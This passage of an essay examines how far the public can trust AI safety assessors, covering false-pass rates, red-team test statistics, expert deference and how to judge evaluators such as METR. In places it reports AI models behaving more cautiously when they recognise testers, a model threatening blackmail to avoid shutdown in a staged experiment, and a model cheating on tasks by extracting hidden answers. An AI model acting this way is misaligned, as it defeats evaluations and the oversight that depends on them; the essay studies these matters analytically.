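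Barnett defends the traditional view with an imagined case. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people do it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When a chicken walks by, Dawn says it is female and the millions say it is male. It would be silly to be 99.9999% sure that the chicken is male, because the disagreement is only between two equally reliable methods. Barnett concludes that when someone could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion counts once. Real assessors do make mistakes, so if twenty of them run the same automated test on the same model, their agreement helps to rule out an error in running the test, but it can't rule out a flaw in the test itself.

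Experts' independence can also be overvalued. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, offers a proof that agreement among experts who judge for themselves is, other things being equal, a better guide to truth than agreement among experts who influence one another. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, identifies the weak step as the assumption that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Experts who influence one another agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. The result reverses if we assume instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false.

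Wright's point holds in the worked example. Suppose Y passes every safe system that X passed and 30% of the unsafe ones X passed. The two assessors now depend on each other more than before, but their joint pass lifts the odds to about 42, slightly higher than the 40 it would give if they were completely independent. The dependence to worry about is a shared blind spot, which is why Wright values experts with different skills and background knowledge, and compares ten identical experts working alone to one person checking the same evidence ten times. Dellsén's practical advice still holds. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the other doctor's diagnosis while she forms her own, and an AI assessor could write down his conclusion before he reads anyone else's.

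### Why real false-pass rates are mostly unknown

Nobody can fill in the table for most real AI assessors, because their false-pass rates are unknown. Some assessors are open about this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations can't currently "act as a 'certification' function". Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR in September 2026 that it is hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

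The obvious way to measure a false-pass rate is to give an assessor many systems known to be unsafe and count how many pass. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the assessor would have to catch 59 unsafe systems in a row. This test is quick to run for spam filters but impractical for catastrophic dangers, because nobody has 59 frontier models that have caused catastrophes.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test that a model passes if it gives no harmful answers to a fixed list of dangerous requests. If the model has probability *p* of answering each request harmfully, independently of the others, it passes a test of *n* requests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. AdvBench, a widely used public list, has 520 requests. A model that answers harmfully once in 100 requests on average has a 0.5% chance of passing a test with that list.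 The chance is 59% for a model that does so once in 1,000 requests and 95% for one that does so once in 10,000.

Kaur's formula also gives likelihood ratios. Suppose someone wants to know whether her model misbehaves once in 100 requests or half as often, and she starts with odds of 4 to 1 on the lower rate. A clean run on AdvBench, with no harmful answers in 520 attempts, raises her odds to about 55 to 1. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result raises them only to 5.2 to 1, and if they are a hundred times lower, to 4.1 to 1. A clean run can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how rare the harm is. Kaur's harm rates are assumptions, and nobody has good figures for weapons of mass destruction.

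Even 520 requests may provide less evidence than they seem to, because test-writers produce many of them by rewording others. If every request has 25 variants and the model's answers to them are mildly correlated, 520 requests carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. This is another instance of the guru problem, since the variants, like a guru's followers, add little independent evidence. The same problem arises between tests. Kaur found that AdvBench and another popular list, HarmBench, partly overlap in the kinds of request they cover, so an assessor who uses one partly repeats the work of an assessor who uses the other.

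Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of requests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that team attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is safe go up ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to match this for harms that occur once in 1,000 requests. But if the team also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A reader therefore needs to know how often the attack works on models with the dangerous capability and how often it works on safe ones. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of the dangerous kind, but almost none publish how often their tests catch these models.

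All this arithmetic assumes that the test resembles real use, which is doubtful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings of the test. Kaur compared the two lists with 9,089 real messages sent to chatbots, and the test requests resembled one another over three times as much as they resembled the messages. But most users aren't trying to build weapons, and the lists might be closer to what real attackers write. This is hard to check because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

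In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings. They note that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. A general-purpose model is more like the software, because its assessor can't know whether somebody will connect it to a calendar or a power station. They also say that modern aircraft accidents have come from people getting hazards and requirements wrong, and none from a failure to check that a system met its specification. An assessor whose measurements are perfect can therefore still pass an unsafe system if he has measured the wrong thing.

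The same gap produces false alarms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports Righetti's argument that a model that scores low on a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores high isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. On this view, people should give more weight to a low score than to a high one.

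But "couldn't do it" is good evidence only if the model tried. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average. More worryingly, older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost one way of detecting this recognition. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

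A model that behaves well only during tests raises the false-pass rate of every assessor whose tests it can recognise. Because these assessors share the same weakness, ten passes from ten honest assessors might be little more evidence of safety than one. Such behaviour also undermines the most promising way to measure false passes, which is to run the test on a reference model. A reference model that doesn't try to hide its abilities will be easier to catch than one that does, and Kaur notes that the test will then look better than it is.

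Systems also change after the verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety buffer between the model and the dangerous threshold, measured in computing power or months, and test again before the model can cover that distance. This is sensible if abilities grow at a predictable pace, but a new tool or technique could use up the buffer suddenly. In the worked example, suppose that later updates make one in ten of the safe systems unsafe and repair none of the unsafe ones. Of the 82 systems that passed, about 68 are still safe and 14 are not. The odds that a passed system is safe have fallen from 12.7 to about 5, although the assessor made no new mistakes.

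Short deadlines make all of these problems worse. NPR found that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the lack of time, so readers can discount its results accordingly. All of these causes can produce false passes even when everyone is honest, and financial pressure on assessors adds to the risk.

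### What an imperfect test is worth

An imperfect test can make trust rational, because Coleman's rule requires only good enough odds, not proof. Some people still conclude that AI systems can't be certified at all. Depp argues in *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay for an advocacy group that opposes licensing, that no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and prompt. That is true, but it is also true of medicines, as Depp acknowledges. Depp thinks testing is essential but objects to using it to decide what is permitted.

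Kaur takes the more useful view that tests are good evidence for some claims and poor evidence for others, and that assessors can work out which before they start. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, they need 299 independent requests for a model that misbehaves once in 100 requests, and about 300,000 for one that misbehaves once in 100,000. Companies could therefore claim more about common harms than they usually do in system cards, but should claim much less about very rare ones. After a clean run of 520 requests, a company could justifiably claim 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than one in 174 requests like these. That result is informative, but it is compatible with over 5,000 harmful answers in a million such requests.

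When the stakes are high enough, no feasible amount of testing is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as justifying a claim about a system so that believing the claim is rational. For critical systems such as aircraft controls, the claim is typically that the system fails less than once in a billion demands. Engineers justify that claim by understanding in detail how the system works, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its errors. An assessor who examined those simpler systems might have good grounds for a "safe" verdict that could never be justified by testing the model alone.

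Evaluators make a similar case for their own work. Stosz told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen, despite his doubts about what the tests show, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs aren't gaming their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. He could be wrong, given how models react to being watched, but tests can support a limited claim like this.

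For any of this to help the public, assessors have to state the limits of their assessments. Kaur looked at nine public reports on frontier models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful answers and the exact number of attempts. Without such figures, a reader has to guess how reliable the assessor is. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be careful, passing 30% of unsafe systems, or lax, passing 80%. She should use the average, 55%, so a pass raises her odds that the system is safe from 4 to about 6.9. Her odds would be 12.7 if she learned that he was careful and 4.75 if she learned that he was lax. Only the careful assessor gains by disclosing his error rate, so if an assessor knows his rate and won't publish it, she has a reason to assume that it is high.

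## Whether lay people should put the expert verdict in place of their own

A reader can use Bayes' theorem to start with her own odds that an AI system is safe and raise or lower them in response to an assessor's verdict. Some philosophers think this gives her opinion too much weight. If the assessor knows far more than she does, it is hard to see why her starting odds should count at all. These philosophers recommend *deference*, which means believing or acting on a verdict because a qualified source gave it, without judging the evidence oneself.

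### Hardwig's case for not thinking for oneself

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave the classic argument for deference. He starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor, and that nuclear power plants are "not safe (enough)". He could investigate any one of these, but life is too short to investigate them all. Someone who tried to work out everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who asked experts.

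Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally defer to an expert if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for his belief. Her reasons are about the expert, for instance that he has spent years studying the question. She can be rational even if she hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, can't tell whether the expert's evidence is any good and wouldn't understand it if she saw it. Most people are in all four positions when Anthropic's testers say how Mythos 5 could help someone make a weapon. If deference like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which would be absurd.

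Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then found 47 events of the kind they wanted in 2.5 million pictures. Many of the authors couldn't have explained how their colleagues had reached a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a lay person can't rationally refuse to defer to someone she recognises as an expert. She can raise objections, but the expert decides whether they are any good, even if they still look good to her afterwards. He allows exceptions when she has reason to think that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can check the argument and ignore the motive. This exception is a big one for AI because the assessor is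 often the developer.

Hardwig also claims that B's reasons aren't evidence for what she believes, which seems wrong. If an assessor passes safe systems more often than unsafe ones, his pass is evidence of safety in the ordinary sense, even for someone who has no idea how he tested. The main argument doesn't need this claim, but it leaves open how much of her own thinking a lay person should give up. She might give the expert's word great weight alongside her own reasons, or stop using her own reasons altogether.

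### The pre-emption thesis

*Pre-emption* means that the expert's verdict replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in a 2012 book. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She may know that she is in a hurry and dreads a fine, but she doesn't count either when deciding whether to stop.

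Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main argument for pre-emption the track record argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. On some range of questions, an expert is right more often than a lay person, and the lay person has good reason to think so.
2. The lay person wants to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false.
3. If she makes up her own mind and then gives the expert's view some extra weight, she will sometimes still contradict the expert.
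4. In the cases where she contradicts the expert, she makes mistakes at her own rate, which is higher than the expert's.
5. If she adopts the expert's view every time, she makes mistakes only at the expert's rate.
6. So she should let the expert's view replace her own reasons.

Suppose the expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the lay person about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the expert will be right on about 27 of those. If the lay person always follows the expert, she gets 90 right on average. If she keeps her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she averages 80, because she loses 13.5 correct answers and gains 3.5.

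Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green only 75% of the time, and if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes, they are right 62.5% of the time. Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow the expert's advice "all of the time".

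Lackey replies that the rats' success doesn't require pre-emption. A person could weigh the expert's word against all her own reasons, find that it outweighs them every time, and do just as well. The humans' poor score also doesn't show that weighing is at fault, since anyone who weighed the evidence properly would see that green was always the better bet.

Her other reply is stronger. Following the expert except when one is certain that he is wrong ought to work even better than always following him. In the example, suppose the lay person overrules the expert only on the five questions where she feels certain, and is right about four of them. Her score rises from 90 to 93. Raz's argument excludes this case because he assumes that no other relevant information is available, and her certainty is relevant information if she tends to feel it when the expert is wrong. In a disagreement the odds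 are 27 to 7 that the expert is right, so she should act on her certainty only if she is at least about four times as likely to feel it when he is wrong as when he is right. Somebody who is certain that a model couldn't help a terrorist because it did badly on an unrelated task probably doesn't meet that standard.

### Defeaters

Some defenders of pre-emption rely less on track records than on *defeaters*, information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the belief, whether or not the belief is true. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Fred, who believes that some widgets are red because they look red, until a colleague tells him that they are under a red light. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer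 tell by looking at them.

Both kinds of defeater can apply to certified safety judgements. If somebody trusts a chatbot because an assessor passed it, she has a rebutting defeater when she learns that a second assessor found it gives lethal advice. She has an undercutting defeater if she learns instead that the first assessor tested a different version, though the chatbot may still be safe. Similarly, news that the testers had marked harmless answers as harmful would undercut a verdict of "unsafe" without showing that the system was safe.

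In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann argue that an expert's opinion is itself an undercutting defeater for a lay person's own reasons. Learning the opinion gives her a reason to believe it, but she also learns that somebody better at the job has already evaluated her evidence. Grundmann illustrates this with Sara, a pupil who hears that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience strongly suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and presumably took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the answer of the person who weighed it best.

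The argument has two premises. The first is that if a lay person combines the expert's verdict with evidence he has already considered, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from his. The second is that a conclusion that differs from his is most likely irrational. So adding the evidence will most likely make her conclusion irrational. Grundmann says the argument holds only if she has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that he relied on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers.

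Suppose a system card reports that testers found three dangerous answers in 520 and passed the model anyway. A reader breaks this rule if she decides, because of those three answers, that the testers must have underestimated the rate, since they knew about the three answers too. She may still think that three is too many for the model to pass, which is a separate objection.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) calls Zagzebski's version of pre-emption "Hobbesian" and finds it especially awkward when the lay person and the expert already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. An amateur who had correctly worked out why a safety test was flawed would have to set her reasons aside once an expert agreed with her. Grundmann replies that she may have been right by accident, so relying on the expert is still safer. That is a fair reason to defer on whether the test is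 flawed. But her understanding of the flaw lets her notice when a later version of the test fixes it, so she has good reason to keep using it for that purpose.

### When the verdict looks absurd

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Anyone would refuse, but a patient who has replaced all his own reasons with the doctor's verdict seems to have no reason left to refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief about the pills more than his belief that the doctor is a good guide.

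Lackey points out that a patient who checks the doctor's advice against what he knows about pills is still weighing his own reasons rather than setting them aside. If he always follows the doctor, he takes the pills even when the advice is absurd. She also asks how the advice could strike him as absurd, since it is absurd only in light of the reasons he is supposed to have stopped using. Some people don't find terrible advice absurd. Someone raised among white supremacists might conscientiously conclude that her community's teachings survive reflection better than anything she could work out alone, and on Zagzebski's view she would then be rational to believe them.

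Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because a reason that counts for nothing can't overturn anything. He is less worried about how the patient notices that something is wrong. The patient's pre-empted reasons still make the advice look crazy to him, much as an optical illusion keeps working on people who know about it. To reject the advice, the patient needs a reason from outside the doctor's field, and he usually has one. If doctors prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, he would have heard about it, so the fact that he hasn't is evidence that other doctors disagree. In other cases a lay person can use logic or knowledge from another discipline, as when someone who isn't a meteorologist doubts a forecast of raining potatoes.

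Grundmann accepts that if the patient lived in a cut-off community and had no idea what other doctors thought, he might be rational to believe the one he had. This sounds awful, but true claims often sound absurd to lay people. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize, and she may then switch to the remaining door. About 85% of people don't switch, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. People who rejected whatever sounded absurd would keep their first door and lose more often. Grundmann adds that incompetent people are often unaware of their incompetence, so a lay person may feel most confident where she has the least reason to be.

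Lackey thinks expert testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else, as jurors do when the prosecution and the defence each bring an expert. If jurors had to put an expert's verdict in place of their own, they would have no way of choosing between the two. Dormandy, in *Three Types of Belief on Authority*, also argues that this pre-emption isn't the best way to reach the truth in two common situations. She thinks people can believe something both on an expert's word and for their own reasons, and be right at least as often as if they had pre-empted.

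People who weigh an expert's verdict alongside their own evidence can expect more from the expert than a correct verdict. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so. Matilda hasn't seen the scans or heard the colleague's reasons. The diagnosis is correct, and she may know that it is, but she can't answer questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert in that position shouldn't simply assert it. A minister who announces that experts have found an AI system safe is often no better placed than Matilda. Somebody who relied wholly on one authority also has little to go on if she later loses faith in it, since she had no reason to gather evidence of her own.

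Lackey's later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* extends her attack to the modified versions of pre-emption. Larry Nassar is the obvious example of such an expert, and *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson 2025) mentions him as someone who had real expertise and misused it. Nassar, a sports physician, told the gymnasts he abused that he was giving them medical treatment, and it would be monstrous to say that his expertise cancelled their reasons for thinking otherwise. Grundmann could reply, correctly, that their reasons came from outside medicine. But then whether expertise cancels a lay person's reasons depends largely on where the expert's field ends, and it is often the expert who decides that.

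### A certified chatbot gives dangerous advice

Suppose a competent assessor has certified a medical chatbot as safe for advising the public. A woman who once nearly died from taking penicillin tells the chatbot about her allergy and asks what to do about a chest infection. It tells her to take the leftover amoxicillin in her cupboard. She knows this advice is dangerous because her doctor warned her years ago that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin.

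If the woman treats the chatbot as an authority and always follows it, she has to take the capsules. Zagzebski would allow her to refuse, but only by letting her count the reason she had discarded. Hardwig would say that she has two experts who disagree, her doctor and the chatbot, so she should suspend belief or consult someone better placed, and in either case she wouldn't take the capsules. Grundmann would treat her doctor's warning as evidence of what other experts think, which pre-emption doesn't require her to set aside. Lackey sees no puzzle, because what the woman knows about penicillin outweighs what the chatbot says.

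Grundmann's view is less plausible if no doctor ever warned her and she worked out from the drug's chemistry that she would react to it. Her reason is now a medical one, she has told the chatbot everything she knows, and she thinks it is better at medicine than she is, so apparently she should believe it. But she needn't take the capsules, because Grundmann allows that high stakes may call for a second opinion before acting, and ringing a pharmacist is almost no trouble. Under Coleman's rule, if a fatal reaction would be 1,000 times worse than the benefit of treating the infection tonight, she needs odds above 1,000 to 1 that the chatbot is right, and a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 gives her only 99 to 1.

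Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should defer to an AI system itself, as distinct from whoever certified it. He rejects pre-emption, partly because a system's good record can convince users that it has already considered whatever they know. Instead, he would have them withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
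- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise they should defer. The woman with the allergy can point to her doctor's disagreement. Lange presents his account as a version of the weighing view, but a rule of deferring except in listed situations looks a lot like Grundmann's limited pre-emption. He also thinks few current AI systems are reliable enough, or open enough to checking, for the rule to apply to them.

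The woman also has to decide what to think of the certificate. The assessor never said that every answer would be right, so one bad answer doesn't contradict him. Suppose the certificate had left her with odds of 12.7 to 1 that the chatbot was safe, that a safe chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, and that an unsafe one does so once in 100. If she got the bad answer in her first conversation, her odds fall by a factor of 100, to about 0.13 to 1, or a probability of 11%. If it was the only bad answer in 300 conversations, they fall to about 2.5 to 1. If she had only seen a stranger's screenshot of it, they should hardly move, because a million conversations with a safe chatbot would produce about 100 such answers for people to post.

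Even a defender of pre-emption has to let the user do this sum, because pre-emption covers only evidence that the expert has considered, and the assessor had finished before the user typed her question. Nor does it cover anything else that users discover after a verdict comes out. Pre-emption therefore suits a certificate less well than a doctor's diagnosis, since a patient can tell her doctor what has happened since the last visit.

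The argument for putting the expert verdict in place of one's own works better against people who dismiss a warning. Suppose a man has used a chatbot happily for a year when an assessor declares it unsafe because it gives lethal advice about a rare combination of drugs. His good year is no reason to doubt her, because she already knew that most users have no trouble, and he has never asked about those drugs.

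The weighing view therefore seems right, but a lay person should usually give almost no weight to her own reading of evidence the expert has already examined. Grundmann concedes that the expert's verdict only partly defeats her own reasons when her evidence of expertise is weak or second-hand. This is usually the case with AI, because most AI assessors have unknown error rates, so weighing and pre-emption recommend much the same behaviour there. Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, a book-length defence of pre-emption, also sets out to leave room for lay people to scrutinise experts.

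### Which part of "safe" is an expert question

So far the argument has been about questions that evidence can answer, such as whether a patient has cancer. Hardwig explicitly limits his case for deference to such questions. But one of his examples is the claim that nuclear power plants are not safe *enough*, and evidence about reactors cannot show how much safety is enough.

William Lowrance gave what became a standard definition of safety in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). A thing is safe if its risks are judged acceptable. On this definition, a verdict of "safe" combines a scientific measurement of how probable and severe the harms are with a judgment about whether people should put up with them. Lowrance thought this judgment was a matter of values and politics. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and disagree about whether it is safe, without either having made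 a mistake.

Lowrance's definition may sound too subjective, but it doesn't make a bridge that is about to collapse safe just because its owner finds the risk acceptable. The definition doesn't leave the decision to the owner, and the people who walk under the bridge would judge the risk differently.

Watson gives the example of an operation that would probably reduce a patient's chronic pain but would keep her from seeing her grandchildren for six months. The surgeon knows more than she does about the operation but less about what those six months are worth to her. She can turn down the operation without disputing anything he says.

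Something similar happened with Covid-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. Britain's vaccination committee recommended against them, citing considerable uncertainty about their safety, while the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. A few days later the British government authorised them anyway, on broader grounds that included disruption to schooling and children's mental health. Watson argues that the committee and the American agency disagreed about the medical question, so lay people should have suspended judgement about it. The committee and the government were answering different questions, but someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought all three were arguing about whether the vaccine was safe.

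AI verdicts mix the two parts in the same way. How much Mythos 5 could help an attacker is a factual question, but Anthropic made a value judgment about how much help is too much when it set its threshold. Illinois legislators made the same sort of judgment when they set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, because they could not have found the right number by experiment.

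### Setting the pass mark

The argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, implies that experts can't just do the measuring and leave all the judging to everybody else. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

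A pass mark illustrates his point. Suppose an assessor scores 100 medical chatbots, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe, and the scores of the two groups overlap. With a lenient pass mark, she fails 4 safe chatbots and passes 6 unsafe ones. With a strict one, she fails 20 safe chatbots and passes 1 unsafe one. The strict mark passes 5 fewer unsafe chatbots but fails 16 more safe ones, so it is better only if passing an unsafe chatbot is more than 3.2 times as bad as failing a safe one. She can't determine that from the scores. She has to compare the harm to patients who get bad advice with the harm to patients who go without good advice. If she uses the customary pass mark, she is relying on someone else's comparison.

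Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. An assessor could report a 93% chance that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 conversations, and hospitals, regulators and patients could each decide whether that was good enough. This fits well with Coleman's rule, under which no single pass mark suits everybody.

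Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report a probability, he thought, a scientist must accept that the evidence supports it, so she still has to decide whether she is sure enough. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can be 93% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Long before scientists have a probability to report, they have to choose methods, describe their data and interpret it, and each choice can make one kind of error more likely than another. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does.

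AI assessors also have to judge doubtful cases. Suppose a chatbot answers 520 questions, and 3 of its answers are clearly dangerous while another 9 are debatable. Its rate of dangerous answers is 0.6% if the assessor counts the debatable ones as safe and 2.3% if she counts them as dangerous, and any probability she reports will depend on that choice. She should publish both figures. But she will have made many other choices, about which questions to ask and how hard to push the chatbot, and a reader who could evaluate all of them would hardly need an assessor.

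In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas says that values may help an expert decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake, but may not stand in for evidence. An assessor may demand extra tests because wrongly passing a system could kill people. But the assessor may not mark a dangerous answer as harmless because she wants the product to succeed, or a harmless answer as dangerous because she wants the product banned.

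Jeffrey's advice has limits but is still worth taking. An assessor who publishes her counts, her probabilities and her treatment of the debatable cases decides much less for the reader than one who publishes the word "safe". The reader then has good reason to defer to a competent assessor about how likely a harm is and how many people would die or fall ill, but should remember that the assessor's values may have nudged those estimates.

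Expert findings about how much harm a system does don't settle who should bear it. Suppose experts find that a medical chatbot would save 1,000 lives a year but cause 10 deaths, mostly among people whose English isn't good enough to catch its mistakes. Medical training doesn't qualify anyone to say that this trade-off is fair, and the people at risk can reject it without disputing either number. Likewise, if experts judge the chatbot unsafe, a patient can accept all their figures and still want to be allowed to use it.

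## How to tell a competent assessor, and when other experts should defer

A reader who wants to defer only to competent assessors has to find out who they are, and she can't do it by checking their tests. This was the main problem in Goldman's *Experts*, the paper with the guru. Goldman imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence that could help her choose between them:

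1. the arguments the experts give, including their replies to each other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. their credentials, and what other experts think of their competence
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a useful test case for the list. It is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. In 2026 it both agreed and disagreed with Anthropic in public.

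### What a member of the public can find out

Goldman calls a claim *esoteric* if only experts can check it, and most claims in a system card are esoteric. A novice can still watch two experts argue and notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps repeating himself. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more, but it is weak because some people are just good at debating.

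Sometimes the argument itself is easier to follow than one might expect. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers let AI models read a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Newspapers reported that AI resorts to blackmail, but most didn't stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options until they got it. Britain's AI Security Institute then complained that many tests of this kind rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. Anyone who knows why drug trials have a placebo group can understand that complaint. Aengus Lynch, who led the experiment, told Transformer that he had wanted to educate people about what the risks look like. That is a good reason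 to run the experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

The public can also read some arguments between assessors and developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating AI research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions. Lay readers can follow these criticisms too, and can read them faster than the 186 pages of Anthropic's next risk report.

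Agreement among experts is harder to use because it is worth little unless the experts could have caught each other's mistakes, and the public often can't tell what they agreed on. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model. Someone who read only that sentence would not learn what the evaluators concluded.

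No AI assessor has a licence comparable to a doctor's, so the public has to judge assessors by where they have worked and who works with them. METR's *Featured Research* mentions a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at the last two. Their work history is good evidence that they know how frontier models are built, but it is also a reason to worry about bias, since some of them are judging former colleagues.

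METR's other interests are fairly easy to look up. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months, announced in August 2026. El Destape reports that some of METR's main donors are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

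An assessor who needs the developer's cooperation next year has a reason to go easy on it, whereas one whose donors fear catastrophe has a reason to sound the alarm. These biases may not cancel out, and listing them doesn't show which is stronger. But a reader can look for verdicts that went against each suspected bias. METR's harsh review in May is hard to explain as a favour to Anthropic. METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's summer models was low, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please frightened donors.

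Goldman was most hopeful about track records, because an esoteric claim can become checkable later. A novice can't evaluate an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, but she can see whether it happens on the predicted day. After several correct predictions, she has good reason to believe the astronomer on other astronomical questions.

METR has a long list of past work, but the list doesn't show how many of its verdicts were right, and for catastrophic dangers nobody knows. By early autumn 2026, it listed 22 evaluations, reviews and investigations, 19 of them marked as done in partnership with a company. The other three all concerned Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen), so every listed assessment of an American developer's work depended on the developer's cooperation.

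METR has at least been open about some of its measurement failures. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) reported that the model had cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. An assessor who admits this is probably more honest than one who prints a single impressive number, though OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication.

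### When only experts can recognise experts

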